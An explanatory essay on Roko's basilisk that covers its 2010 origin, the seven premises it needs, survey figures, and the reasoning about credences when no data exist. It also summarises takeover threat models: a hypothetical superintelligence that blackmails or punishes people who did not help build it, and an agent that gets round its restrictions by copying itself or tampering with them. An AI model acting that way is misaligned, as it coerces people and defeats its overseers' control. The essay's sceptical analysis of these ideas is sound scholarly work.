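# Arguments about punishing or rewarding superintelligences: what they can support without empirical data

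## What do arguments about punishing or rewarding superintelligences claim?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Since 2010, people on internet forums have argued over how such a system would treat those who lived before it. In the best-known scenario, it punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it, while in another it rewards those who helped. Anyone who accepts either scenario seems to have a reason to help build the system now, typically by giving money or work.

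A superintelligence that does not exist yet cannot send anyone a threat. Writers on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, call a threat acausal when people attribute it to an agent that cannot physically affect them at the time they choose. An acausal promise offers a reward instead of a punishment. If either works at all, it works because a person predicts what the agent would later do and changes her behaviour accordingly.

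The punishment scenario is called Roko's basilisk, after the user Roko, who posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog whose users had a strong interest in decision theory and AI. Most people who discussed it there rejected it, both at the time and afterwards, though many later accounts leave that out.

### How a threat could reach backwards

The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, recommends it. Now suppose the players are exact copies of each other. They will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory still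 recommends defecting, because neither copy's move causes the other's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, proposed a "timeless" decision theory under which the copies would cooperate and collect their $10. It is one of the logical decision theories, in which an agent takes into account that other agents may predict or mirror its reasoning. Two such agents can cooperate without meeting or even living in the same century.

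Roko noticed that the same mechanism might also work for threats. In LessWrong's version, Alice lives now and Bob will live later. Bob is a program that produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's complete source code, so she knows this before he exists. If she is also certain that Bob will exist, her knowledge alone seems to force her to pay. The example assumes a great deal about what Alice knows.

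### The post and the ban

Roko's post, published on 23 July 2010, criticized "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a safe superintelligence should pursue roughly what humanity would want after further thought and moral progress. Roko argued that an AI with this aim would want to exist as early as possible, since people die every day whom it could have saved. It might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had never thought about the matter would be safe, while those who had thought about this very argument would be in the most danger, because they were best placed to model the AI's reasoning. The argument was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because thinking about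 it was supposed to put people in danger. David Langford had already used the name in a 1988 science fiction story about an image that harms whoever sees it.

The post also offered a way to avoid the punishment, which retellings usually leave out. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, describes it as buying a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate the winnings. On one interpretation of quantum physics, some version of the buyer wins in some branch of reality, and Roko thought this would count as payment.

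Retellings also tend to reverse Roko's conclusion. As Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), Roko wanted nobody to build an AI of that kind, rather than wanting people to build it to save themselves. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob against Yudkowsky's institute rather than donations, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." The confusion arises because someone who asserts that P implies Q may be arguing for Q, or may find Q intolerable and be arguing against P. Bensinger added that the websites that described the basilisk as a fund-raising argument cited no case of anyone using it to raise funds.

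Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in the comment thread, deleted the post within four hours, according to RationalWiki, and banned the topic. He did not ban Roko, who left soon afterwards and removed his own writings. The ban on the topic lasted until October 2015. Outsiders took it as a sign that the forum's members believed the argument, and members had little chance to correct them because they could not discuss the subject there.

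Yudkowsky later wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko's original scenario might be right. He worried that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. He was also outraged that Roko had published it while believing that it endangered readers. One commenter under Bensinger's post doubted the official history and said that many members had found something similar plausible even while rejecting Roko's exact version. The ban supports that reading for Yudkowsky, at least in 2010, but it is much weaker evidence of what other members believed.

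### How many people believed or feared it

The best figures come from a poll of the forum's readers and of people who had drifted to related blogs. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) covers 3,083 respondents, who took part between 24 March and 1 May of that year. Nearly 1,500 of them answered the question whether Roko's argument was correct:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
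| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

Even the 5.1% is probably too high as a measure of belief. Eight of the 75 had said they did not know what the basilisk was. A few percent of respondents will agree to almost anything in a poll, and the organiser regretted not including a control question about whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. However, some believers might have hidden their belief out of embarrassment.

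More respondents had feared the basilisk than believed in it, but most of them worried only briefly. About one in five had at some time felt anxious about it, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. Of the 1,518 who gave the longest time they had spent worrying, 714 had not worried at all, 711 had stopped within an hour, and 93 had worried for a day or longer, including 13 who had worried for a month or more.

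These respondents were self-selected and answered six years after the post, so the poll cannot show how readers felt in July 2010. A few people did suffer. Roko mentioned someone at Yudkowsky's institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea, and RationalWiki's editors wrote their article after distressed readers began to email them. In 2025 the New York Times quoted Ziz LaSota, the blogger after whom the group known as the Zizians is named, as having come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. Roko's AI, by contrast, would have punished people for doing too little to save it.

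### The seven premises

Roko's version depends on details that later writers dropped, such as the goal of extrapolated volition. Without them, the general argument needs seven premises.

1. Someone will build a superintelligent agent. Roko assumed further that a single such system would end up in control and that its aims would be benevolent.

2. The agent will care what people did before it existed. In Roko's version it cares because every day of delay has cost lives.

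3. It can identify those people and reach them, or reach copies of them. A person may have died long before the agent appears, so the usual story has the agent run a simulation of her. For that it would need detailed records of her, which may not survive. She, for her part, would have to regard the suffering of the simulation as her own.

4. It will carry out the punishment or reward although the past can no longer change. Forum members mostly objected here, on the ground that the agent would spend resources and gain nothing.

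5. People today can predict this policy well enough for it to influence them. Alice could do so because she had Bob's code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to bring it about.

6. They can know which act the agent wants. Roko's agent wanted donations towards reducing existential risk. In popular retellings it wants help with building AI. Someone who thinks that AI is itself the largest existential risk cannot easily satisfy both.

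7. No opposed agent is as likely. An opposed agent is one that would punish the very act which the first agent would reward. According to RationalWiki's article, Yudkowsky raised this possibility in the original discussion, and in 2020 Roko himself granted that the basilisk faces the objection which critics have long made to Pascal's wager: there are many possible gods, and they want different things.

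The argument needs all seven premises. Someone can accept premise 1, as many AI researchers do, and still have no reason to fear punishment, because premise 1 doesn't establish that the agent would take an interest in her. Rejecting premise 4 or 5 doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe, since it could harm people for reasons unrelated to their earlier actions.

The reward version requires the same steps. Someone must build the agent, and it must care who helped, find them or their copies, and reward them for help it has already received. People must foresee all this and know what earns the reward, and there must be no equally likely agent that would punish them for the same help. A commenter under Bensinger's post imagined how the two versions might compete. One rival to the basilisk could threaten the same torture but add a splendid reward for supporters, a second could offer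 the same terms for a contribution of one cent, and a third could drop the torture. The commenter expected most people to prefer the third. Another reader replied that an AI can promise anything, and that the most successful bidder might be one that never intends to keep its promise. This reply questions premise 4, that the agent will follow through, and the appeal of a reward is no evidence that it will.

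The punishment and reward versions have one real difference. A person can adopt a policy of ignoring all threats, and if an agent can predict her policy, it has no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky recommended this in his first angry reply, together with accepting any acausal trade that benefits both sides. The policy is a defence against the basilisk but doesn't apply to the promise of a reward, so the case against that promise has to rest on the other premises.

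### Credence, likelihood ratio, expected value and data

Hardly anyone in this debate claims to know that the premises are true, and sceptics seldom claim to have refuted all of them. Both sides have credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone who is fairly sure she locked her front door might have a credence of 0.9 that she did. Roko wrote some months later that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and he put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500.

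A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move a credence. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a neighbour's car is outside 90% of the time when she is at home. She sometimes takes the train, so it is also outside 30% of the time when she is out. Seeing the car has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so it multiplies the odds that she is at home by three. Someone who began at even odds should move to three to one, a credence of 75%. If the car were outside equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it should not change the observer's credence.

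The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a driver can buy a parking ticket for $4 or risk a fine of $60. If she puts the chance of an inspection at 5%, the expected cost of not paying is $3, and on money alone she should take the risk. At 10% the expected cost is $6, and she should buy the ticket. Her choice depends on the chance of an inspection, which she could check by watching the street for a few weeks. The basilisk argument has the same form but replaces the fine with a vast punishment. If the punishment is vast enough, avoiding it can seem worthwhile at any probability above zero, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

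Data are observations that could have come out otherwise. The 2016 survey produced data, since half the respondents could have called the argument correct, but they did not. The tale of Alice and Bob is an argument. Its author decided what Bob's program does, so no observation could change its ending, but it may still show readers a consequence they had missed. An analogy, such as the one with Pascal's wager, applies what people think about a familiar case to a new one, but does not establish whether the two cases are alike in the relevant ways.

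Stories are harder to separate from evidence than one would expect. A member of the forum recalled that he had always thought the existence of Hell absurdly improbable, but that it felt more probable after he read the description of Hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The nightmares of 2010 were real, but they are data only about people who read frightening arguments. An anxious reader would have had them whether or not any future system is going to punish anybody, so their likelihood ratio is about 1.

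## Why are there no observations to test them?

Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so nobody has seen how one treats the people who lived before it. Researchers also have no similar cases, well-tested theory or experiments that could show whether a superintelligence would punish or reward people. Other fields can use these when direct observations are missing. Insurers can quote a price to a driver who has never had an accident, and astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth although no human has watched one do it, because they can rely on similar cases or a well-tested theory.

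### No past cases to count

An insurer estimates how likely a new customer is to crash by looking at accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. Others have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can learn from these whether people will develop a superintelligence or lose control of it.

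Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find reference classes anyway, and the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending heavily on the comparison. Comparing with asteroids, supernovae and other known threats to humanity gives at most 0.056% over fifty years. Comparing with the arrival of a more intelligent species gives anything from zero to 67%, because humans wiped out many large animals soon after reaching new lands but left most other species alive. Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate must rely on.

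All these classes concern extinction or the loss of resources. For punishment, the closest comparison may be new governments that punish people who failed to support them before they took power. But such governments usually want to frighten living opponents, consist of humans who can bear a grudge, and can reach the people they punish. People have to assume the same things about a superintelligence to accept premises 2, 3 and 4, so the comparison presupposes much of what it should establish.

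One of Freitas-Groff's methods estimates the chance that a threatening invention will cause extinction. It starts from a standard neutral assumption about an unknown probability and then counts past cases. If *n* threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimated chance for the next one is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which is 0.5% after 99 inventions. No superintelligence has existed that could have punished its predecessors, so for that question *n* is 0 and the formula gives 50%, the same as its starting assumption.

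### No safe test and no traces

A drug company without past cases can run a trial, but the equivalent here would be to build the agent and wait to see what it does. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) argues that unless people are already confident that AI will not kill everyone, they should not find out by experiment, and that even indirect evidence usually requires someone to build powerful AI. In the popular version of the basilisk, the agent wants people to build it, so anyone who built it to check whether the threat was real would already have done what it wanted.

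The punishment also offers people today no evidence to inspect, because it lies in the future and has had no effects yet. Historians can investigate a massacre because it left graves, letters and witnesses. If the victim is a simulated copy, the punishment would take place inside a computer that nobody has built.

Some people on the forum where Roko posted his argument have pointed out that they might already be living in a simulation. In that case a person could experience the punishment herself, but only after making her choice. Until then, her life would look the same as a life outside any simulation. Even if a disaster followed, it would be hard to tell whether it was the punishment, because people also fall ill and lose their jobs for ordinary reasons.

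The gaps do not affect every premise equally.

| Premise | What people can observe now | What they could observe only later | What they may never observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone will build a superintelligent agent | Progress in AI, as indirect evidence | The agent itself | That nobody will ever build one |
| 2. It will care what people did before it existed | The apparent aims of present AI systems, which may differ from its own | Its behaviour and its reports about its aims | Its real aims, if it hides them |
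| 3. It can identify and reach those people, or copies of them | Which records of people survive | Whether anyone can simulate a person in detail | Whether a copy of someone long dead is accurate |
| 4. It will carry out the punishment or reward | Whether people and existing programs carry out threats that no longer pay | How it treats people | How it treats copies in a hidden simulation |
| 5. People today can predict its policy | How well people predict existing AI systems | Whether today's predictions match its behaviour | Whether they would have matched, if nobody builds it |
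| 6. They can know which act it wants | Which acts people think it wants, and how far they agree | Which acts it punishes or rewards | What agents that nobody built would have wanted |
| 7. No opposed agent is as likely | Nothing direct | Which agent appeared | How likely the alternatives were |

Almost all the evidence people can gather now is indirect. Experiments on current AI systems, for instance, bear on premises 2, 4 and 5 only if later systems resemble current ones. Direct observations would come too late for anyone deciding today whether to give money to an AI project.

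Premise 3 also raises a question that no observation could answer. If engineers made a perfect copy of a dead woman, they could compare its memories with her letters, but this would not settle whether she had any reason, while alive, to regard the copy's suffering as her own.

Premise 7 would stay uncertain even after a superintelligence appeared, because the arrival of one agent would reveal little about whether its opponent had been equally likely. Similarly, drawing a single red ball from an urn shows that the urn contained red balls, but barely helps to distinguish an urn that is 60% red from one that is 50% red.

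### Could a formal model replace the test?

When an experiment is too dangerous, researchers can sometimes study a simplified model instead. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a model would have to contain for researchers to learn from it whether AI would cause extinction. They explain their method with the example of a rocket whose builder is sure it will land on the Moon. A friend objects that the rocket is aimed at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away.

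An accurate physical model would settle the dispute, but it may need calculus, which neither of them understands and perhaps nobody has invented yet. A rough model can still help them judge the friend's objection if it includes the things the objection is about. It must represent where the rocket points and where the Moon is, let the Moon move, and allow them to work out how long the journey takes. A drawing with a stationary Moon wouldn't help. Even a model that meets all these conditions might fail, for example by leaving out the Moon's diameter.

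The hypothesis that interests Kovarik and colleagues is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The usual argument for it has four steps. People cannot specify exactly what they value. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources. Humans need those surroundings to survive. And a sufficiently powerful agent would get round any restrictions that people placed on it. To be informative about this argument, a model must meet five conditions:

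- Its designers must have tried to represent reality with some accuracy. The rules of chess are a good model of chess but a poor one of a war between medieval kingdoms.
- Concepts such as happiness and harm must not be basic elements of the model. If the agent has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the problem of specifying values has disappeared.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
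- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash does not qualify.
- The agent must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might act through others who respond flexibly, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions because they are part of its surroundings, or exploit something that its designers did not know.

For a mathematical proof, experts must also be able to work out a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some kinds of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each of those conditions makes a model more complicated and therefore harder to solve, so models simple enough for a proof tend to leave out what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the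 danger is real.

This conclusion is about methods, and the paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It assumes an agent with unlimited power to optimise, which may never exist, and leaves open that researchers could split the question into smaller problems and solve those separately. It studies only extinction and never discusses punishment.

Their method does transfer, however. In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice has read Bob's complete source code, so premise 5 cannot fail. Premise 7 holds because there is only one Bob, and premise 4 holds because his program settles in advance that he will follow through. The story can illustrate how a threat might work if these premises were true, but it can't show whether they are. A more informative model would need a person who understands the agent only vaguely, several possible agents with conflicting demands, and an agent that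 can decide afterwards whether the punishment is worth carrying out. Each addition would make the model harder to solve.

### Why asteroids are easier

Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroid impacts as an exception among threats to humanity, because scientists have both past cases and a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact it would take to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests.

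Astronomers can also track a single asteroid. In December 2024 they found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA raised the probability to 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day it cut the figure to 1.5%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). After further observations, NASA lowered it to 0.004%.

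The probability rose before it fell because astronomers were eliminating possible orbits. As ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains, orbits that hit the Earth at first made up a growing share of those that remained. Suppose 3 of 100 possible orbits hit the Earth. If new observations eliminate 50 of the harmless ones, the probability doubles from 3% to 6%. If the next observations eliminate the three dangerous ones, it drops to zero.

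Astronomers then ruled out an impact with the Moon on the same date, using observations that the James Webb Space Telescope made on 18 and 26 February 2026 (NASA, 2026). Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reports that the chance of a lunar impact had stood at 4.3% until they calculated that the asteroid would miss by 21,200 kilometres.

Neither the possible asteroid collision in 2032 nor a future punishment could leave a trace before it happened. But the asteroid already existed in 2025, so astronomers could measure its position and use well-tested laws of motion to predict where it would be seven years later. A punishing superintelligence does not exist yet, so no one can track it, and no tested law connects present AI systems with how a much later one would treat its predecessors.

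Because of this difference, experts agree more closely about asteroid impacts than about extinction by AI. When the estimated risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked, NASA put it at 3.1% and the European Space Agency at 2.8%. For extinction by AI before 2100, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts still gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters with strong track records gave at most a hundredth of that.

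Asteroids also do not depend on what people believe about them. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that one can estimate the risk of an impact without considering human activity, whereas AI exists only because people make it. The basilisk depends even more on human beliefs, because its threat can work only on people who take it seriously.

### The chess engine

A forum member who feared the basilisk had a different answer to the objection that nobody can know what a future superintelligence would want. Perhaps people can predict some of its preferences without being nearly as clever as it is. Stockfish, a computer program, plays chess far better than any human, and nobody can foresee its exact moves, but anyone who knows the rules can tell that it would usually give up a pawn rather than a queen.

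This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that people can know nothing about a more intelligent agent. But the prediction about the queen works because the rules specify how the pieces move and what counts as winning. In losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, a queen can be a burden because the rules force it to capture whenever it can. Someone who did not know which game the program was playing could not tell from its skill alone whether it would try to keep its queen. She would probably guess ordinary chess, and reasonably, but only because she knows that people play it far more often.

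People don't know what goal a superintelligence will have or what means will be available to it, and there are no earlier superintelligences to learn from. They therefore lack the equivalent of both the rules of chess and a record of past games. The forum member thought the rules alone were enough, which is roughly true for ordinary chess.

The strongest support for the analogy is that some preferences are useful for almost any goal. An agent can seldom achieve anything if it does not exist, so one might expect it to favour its own existence, much as a chess player favours having a queen. But by the time an agent can punish anyone, it already exists. Premise 4 requires that it would then spend resources punishing people who had failed to help, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that.

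### When silence counts as evidence

Nobody has reported a punishment by a superintelligence. A sceptic may count this against the basilisk, and a believer may answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That proverb goes back at least to the geologists of the 1890s. One of them, Dugald Bell, often gets the credit for it, but he treated missing evidence as evidence of absence when it suited the case. Some of his colleagues believed that the sea had once covered the land and that melting glaciers had drifted across the water, dropping foreign boulders. Bell replied in 1897 that so much water would have left marks all over the country. Geologists had found hardly any, so he concluded that the sea had not been there.

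We can use the likelihood ratio to see when this reasoning works. Let *p* be the probability of finding evidence if a hypothesis is true, and *q* the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio of finding nothing is then (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*). Suppose Bell had a 95% chance of finding marks if the sea had been there, and a 5% chance of finding something similar if it had not. If he found nothing, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19, and someone who started at even odds should end with a 5% credence that the sea had been there.

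Finding no evidence means much less when evidence is hard to find. Palaeontologists thought the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the age of the dinosaurs, because they knew of no later fossils. Then in 1938 someone caught a live one off South Africa. If a surviving species had only a 2% chance of leaving a fossil that anyone would find, and an extinct one had none, the lack of later fossils had a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and should have lowered a 50% estimate of survival only to 49.5%.

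For a punishment that lies in the future, *p* and *q* are both zero, because people today would see nothing whether or not the agent is going to exist. The ratio is exactly 1, so the silence supports neither side. A sceptic cannot cite the lack of punishment since 2010 as evidence against the argument, and a believer cannot cite it as a successful prediction, because everyone else expects it too.

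The calculation changes if the agent could contact people before they choose. An agent that runs a simulation could threaten its inhabitants directly, which would probably work better than leaving them to deduce the threat from decision theory. If such an agent would send a message half the time, and nobody would receive one if there were no such agent, then receiving no message halves the odds of this version. A believer can reply that the original person received no message, so an accurate copy of her must not receive one either. That answers the objection, but it also brings the ratio back to 1, so the silence is not evidence either way.

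The lack of agreement about what a superintelligence would want does count against premise 5. If people today could predict its policy, those who have thought hard about it should be starting to agree, but they still disagree even about whether it would reward or punish people for helping to build AI. Suppose this much disagreement would have a probability of 50% if premise 5 were true and 90% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which would lower a credence of 50% in the premise to 36%. Nobody has measured either probability, so the size of the drop is a guess, but it is hard to see why disagreement would be more likely if people could predict the policy.

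## How much can an argument support without data?

When people form credences about claims they cannot test, they often have only arguments to go on, and the resulting credences can be reasonable. But a credence alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who has studied a claim for years and someone who has only just heard of it can both give it a credence of 0.5.

### The balance and the weight of evidence

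In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance depends on how far the favourable evidence exceeds the unfavourable, and it determines how probable a conclusion is. The weight is the total amount of relevant evidence on both sides. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it makes the conclusion more or less probable.

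Keynes imagined drawing a ball from one of two urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and nothing suggests that either colour is more common. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 in both cases, but the evidence has more weight when we know what the urn contains.

In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James M. Joyce connected the weight of evidence with how stable a credence remains when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has never been tossed, while another has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A gambler who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should have a credence of 0.5, for each coin, that it will land heads next. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, her credence in heads should rise to about 0.92 for the first coin but only to about 0.505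 for the second.

A credence of 0.5 that the agent will carry out its punishment or reward (premise 4) is like the credence about the untested coin. It mostly reflects ignorance, and one good objection or experiment might change it a lot. But ignorance is no reason to reject the premise. Keynes held that evidence has the same weight for a claim as for its denial, so a sceptic who relies on the same thin evidence as a believer has no firmer basis for her credence. He also denied that a conclusion with more weight behind it is more likely to be right.

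Keynes was unsure how much weight matters in practice. He thought people should often gather more evidence before they act, but could find no principle for deciding when to stop. He returned to the subject in his *General Theory*, where he warned against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters when forming expectations. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he did not mean the same thing by "very uncertain" as by "very improbable". The premises about a superintelligence's motives are very uncertain in this sense, whatever credence someone gives them.

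### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, a person should have an imprecise credence, which is a range instead of a single number. *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a person's state of mind as a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a precise probability. The lowest and highest probabilities they give a claim are the ends of its range.

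Suppose someone's credence in premise 4 ranges from 0.1% to 10%, and she makes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the premise. Each avatar updates separately, so the lower end rises to 0.3% and the upper end to 25%. Her range is now wider, even though every avatar became more confident in the premise.

She could never learn anything if the range ran from 0 to 1, leaving out only the two endpoints, though that may seem the most cautious choice. However strong the evidence, some avatar would have started with a credence so low that it still ended up near 0, and another with a credence so high that it still ended up near 1. Someone who literally believes that a superintelligence might do anything could therefore not change her mind even after observing one. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and Vallinder examines it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief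 Inertia*.

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. He bases this on how people should respond to a series of bets. Philosophers also disagree about how to make decisions with imprecise credences. Even if Elga is right about ideal agents, ordinary people can give a range to show how much their estimates vary when they think about a question in different ways.

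### What is a persuasive argument worth?

Hearing a persuasive argument is an observation, so it can have a likelihood ratio. Suppose that if a conclusion is true, there is a 90% chance that someone will come up with a persuasive argument for it. If it is false, the chance is 60%, because clever people can make a good case for many false claims. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 999 should move to 1.5 to 999, which raises her credence from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

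By the same figures, failing to find any persuasive argument would multiply her odds by 0.1 / 0.4, or one quarter. This would change her odds more than finding one, because she expected to find one in either case.

These probabilities are only illustrations, but the real ratio for a famous argument is often low, because people pass on striking arguments and forget the rest. Suppose a writer has a 30% chance of making a persuasive case for a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the writer succeeds, the ratio is 3. If 20 writers try independently and a reader learns only that at least one succeeded, the ratio falls to 1.14, because the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if the claim is true and 88% if it is false. Roko's post became famous partly because it was frightening and because Yudkowsky banned the topic, and neither reason depends on whether its premises are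 true.

Selection also affects whose views a person hears. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), warned that the people he talked to most about the risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned". He tried to allow for this but found it difficult. Someone who reads only sceptics faces the opposite bias.

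A reader who understands an argument can check it instead of just counting its existence as evidence. A mathematician who checks a proof and finds no mistake can become almost certain of a theorem she had doubted, because a false theorem has no correct proof. Careful readers can likewise check whether the basilisk's conclusion follows from the seven premises. But they can't learn this way whether a superintelligence will care about the past, so even a valid argument wouldn't remove their doubts about the premises.

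### Multiplying the seven premises

The conclusion needs all seven premises, so its probability depends on the chance that they are all true. That chance is the probability of premise 1, multiplied by the probability of premise 2 if premise 1 is true, then by the probability of premise 3 if the first two are true, and so on. The table shows the result for someone who assigns the same probability at every step.

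| Credence in each premise, given those before it | Chance that all seven are true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million |

Roko's estimate of 1 in 500 for the harm he had in mind corresponds to a probability of about 41% at each step. Someone who gives every premise 50% and then becomes certain of premise 1 should only double her estimate for the conclusion, from 0.8% to 1.6%. Evidence that somebody will build a superintelligence therefore adds little to the case for fearing punishment.

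Carlsmith used the same method to estimate the risk that AI systems will seek power and cause a catastrophe by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build capable systems that plan and understand how power works, an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so, and a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. He then gave a 65% chance of harmful attempts to gain power that cause over $1 trillion of damage, a 40% chance that these will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses control, and a 95% chance that this will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives about 5%. Using low and high figures for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

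Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid such long multiplications. His best-known example, retold in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at 75%.

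Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's list of three mistakes. People forget to assume the earlier stages have succeeded, or they cannot imagine how much that success would change their views. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors or engineers could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he saw no other route likely enough to matter. He said businesses routinely multiply probabilities in this way to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, with fairly good results. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine oneself properly convinced by events that have not happened.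 Carlsmith added that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to be true.

All three mistakes are possible with the seven premises, but they are not equally serious. Someone estimating premise 5 has to imagine that there is already an agent that cares about the past, can reach people and follows through on its threats. If this would astonish her, she should also imagine having lost some confidence in her other opinions about AI, and she might then give premise 5 a higher probability than she would today.

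Other ways a person could be punished matter less to the argument. She could be punished if the first four premises were true, whether or not the rest were, and the chance of that is about 6% if each premise has a 50% chance. But the punishment would give her no reason to help build AI if she could not predict the agent's policy or tell which act it wanted. An argument about what people should do needs more premises than a forecast that something bad will happen to them.

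The biggest problem is that the result depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. If every premise gets 50%, splitting premise 3 into identifying people and reaching them makes eight premises and a total of 0.4%, while combining the original seven into three gives 12.5%. Believers can raise the total by listing many separate ways in which an AI might come to punish people. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this error. If ten independent ways each get 7%, there is a 52% chance that at least one will happen, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the chance is under 10%.

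However the argument is divided, the chance that all its premises are true cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one is true. With seven premises, a person who gives premise 4 a credence of 1% should give the whole argument at most 1%, even if she is certain of the other six. Multiplying the credences is most useful for finding the premise that deserves the most scrutiny.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

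A sceptic who gives every premise 10% will put the argument's probability at one in ten million. Can she really be that sure? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the result holds only if the calculation and everything it relies on are sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the expert's argument is sound, then:

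P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

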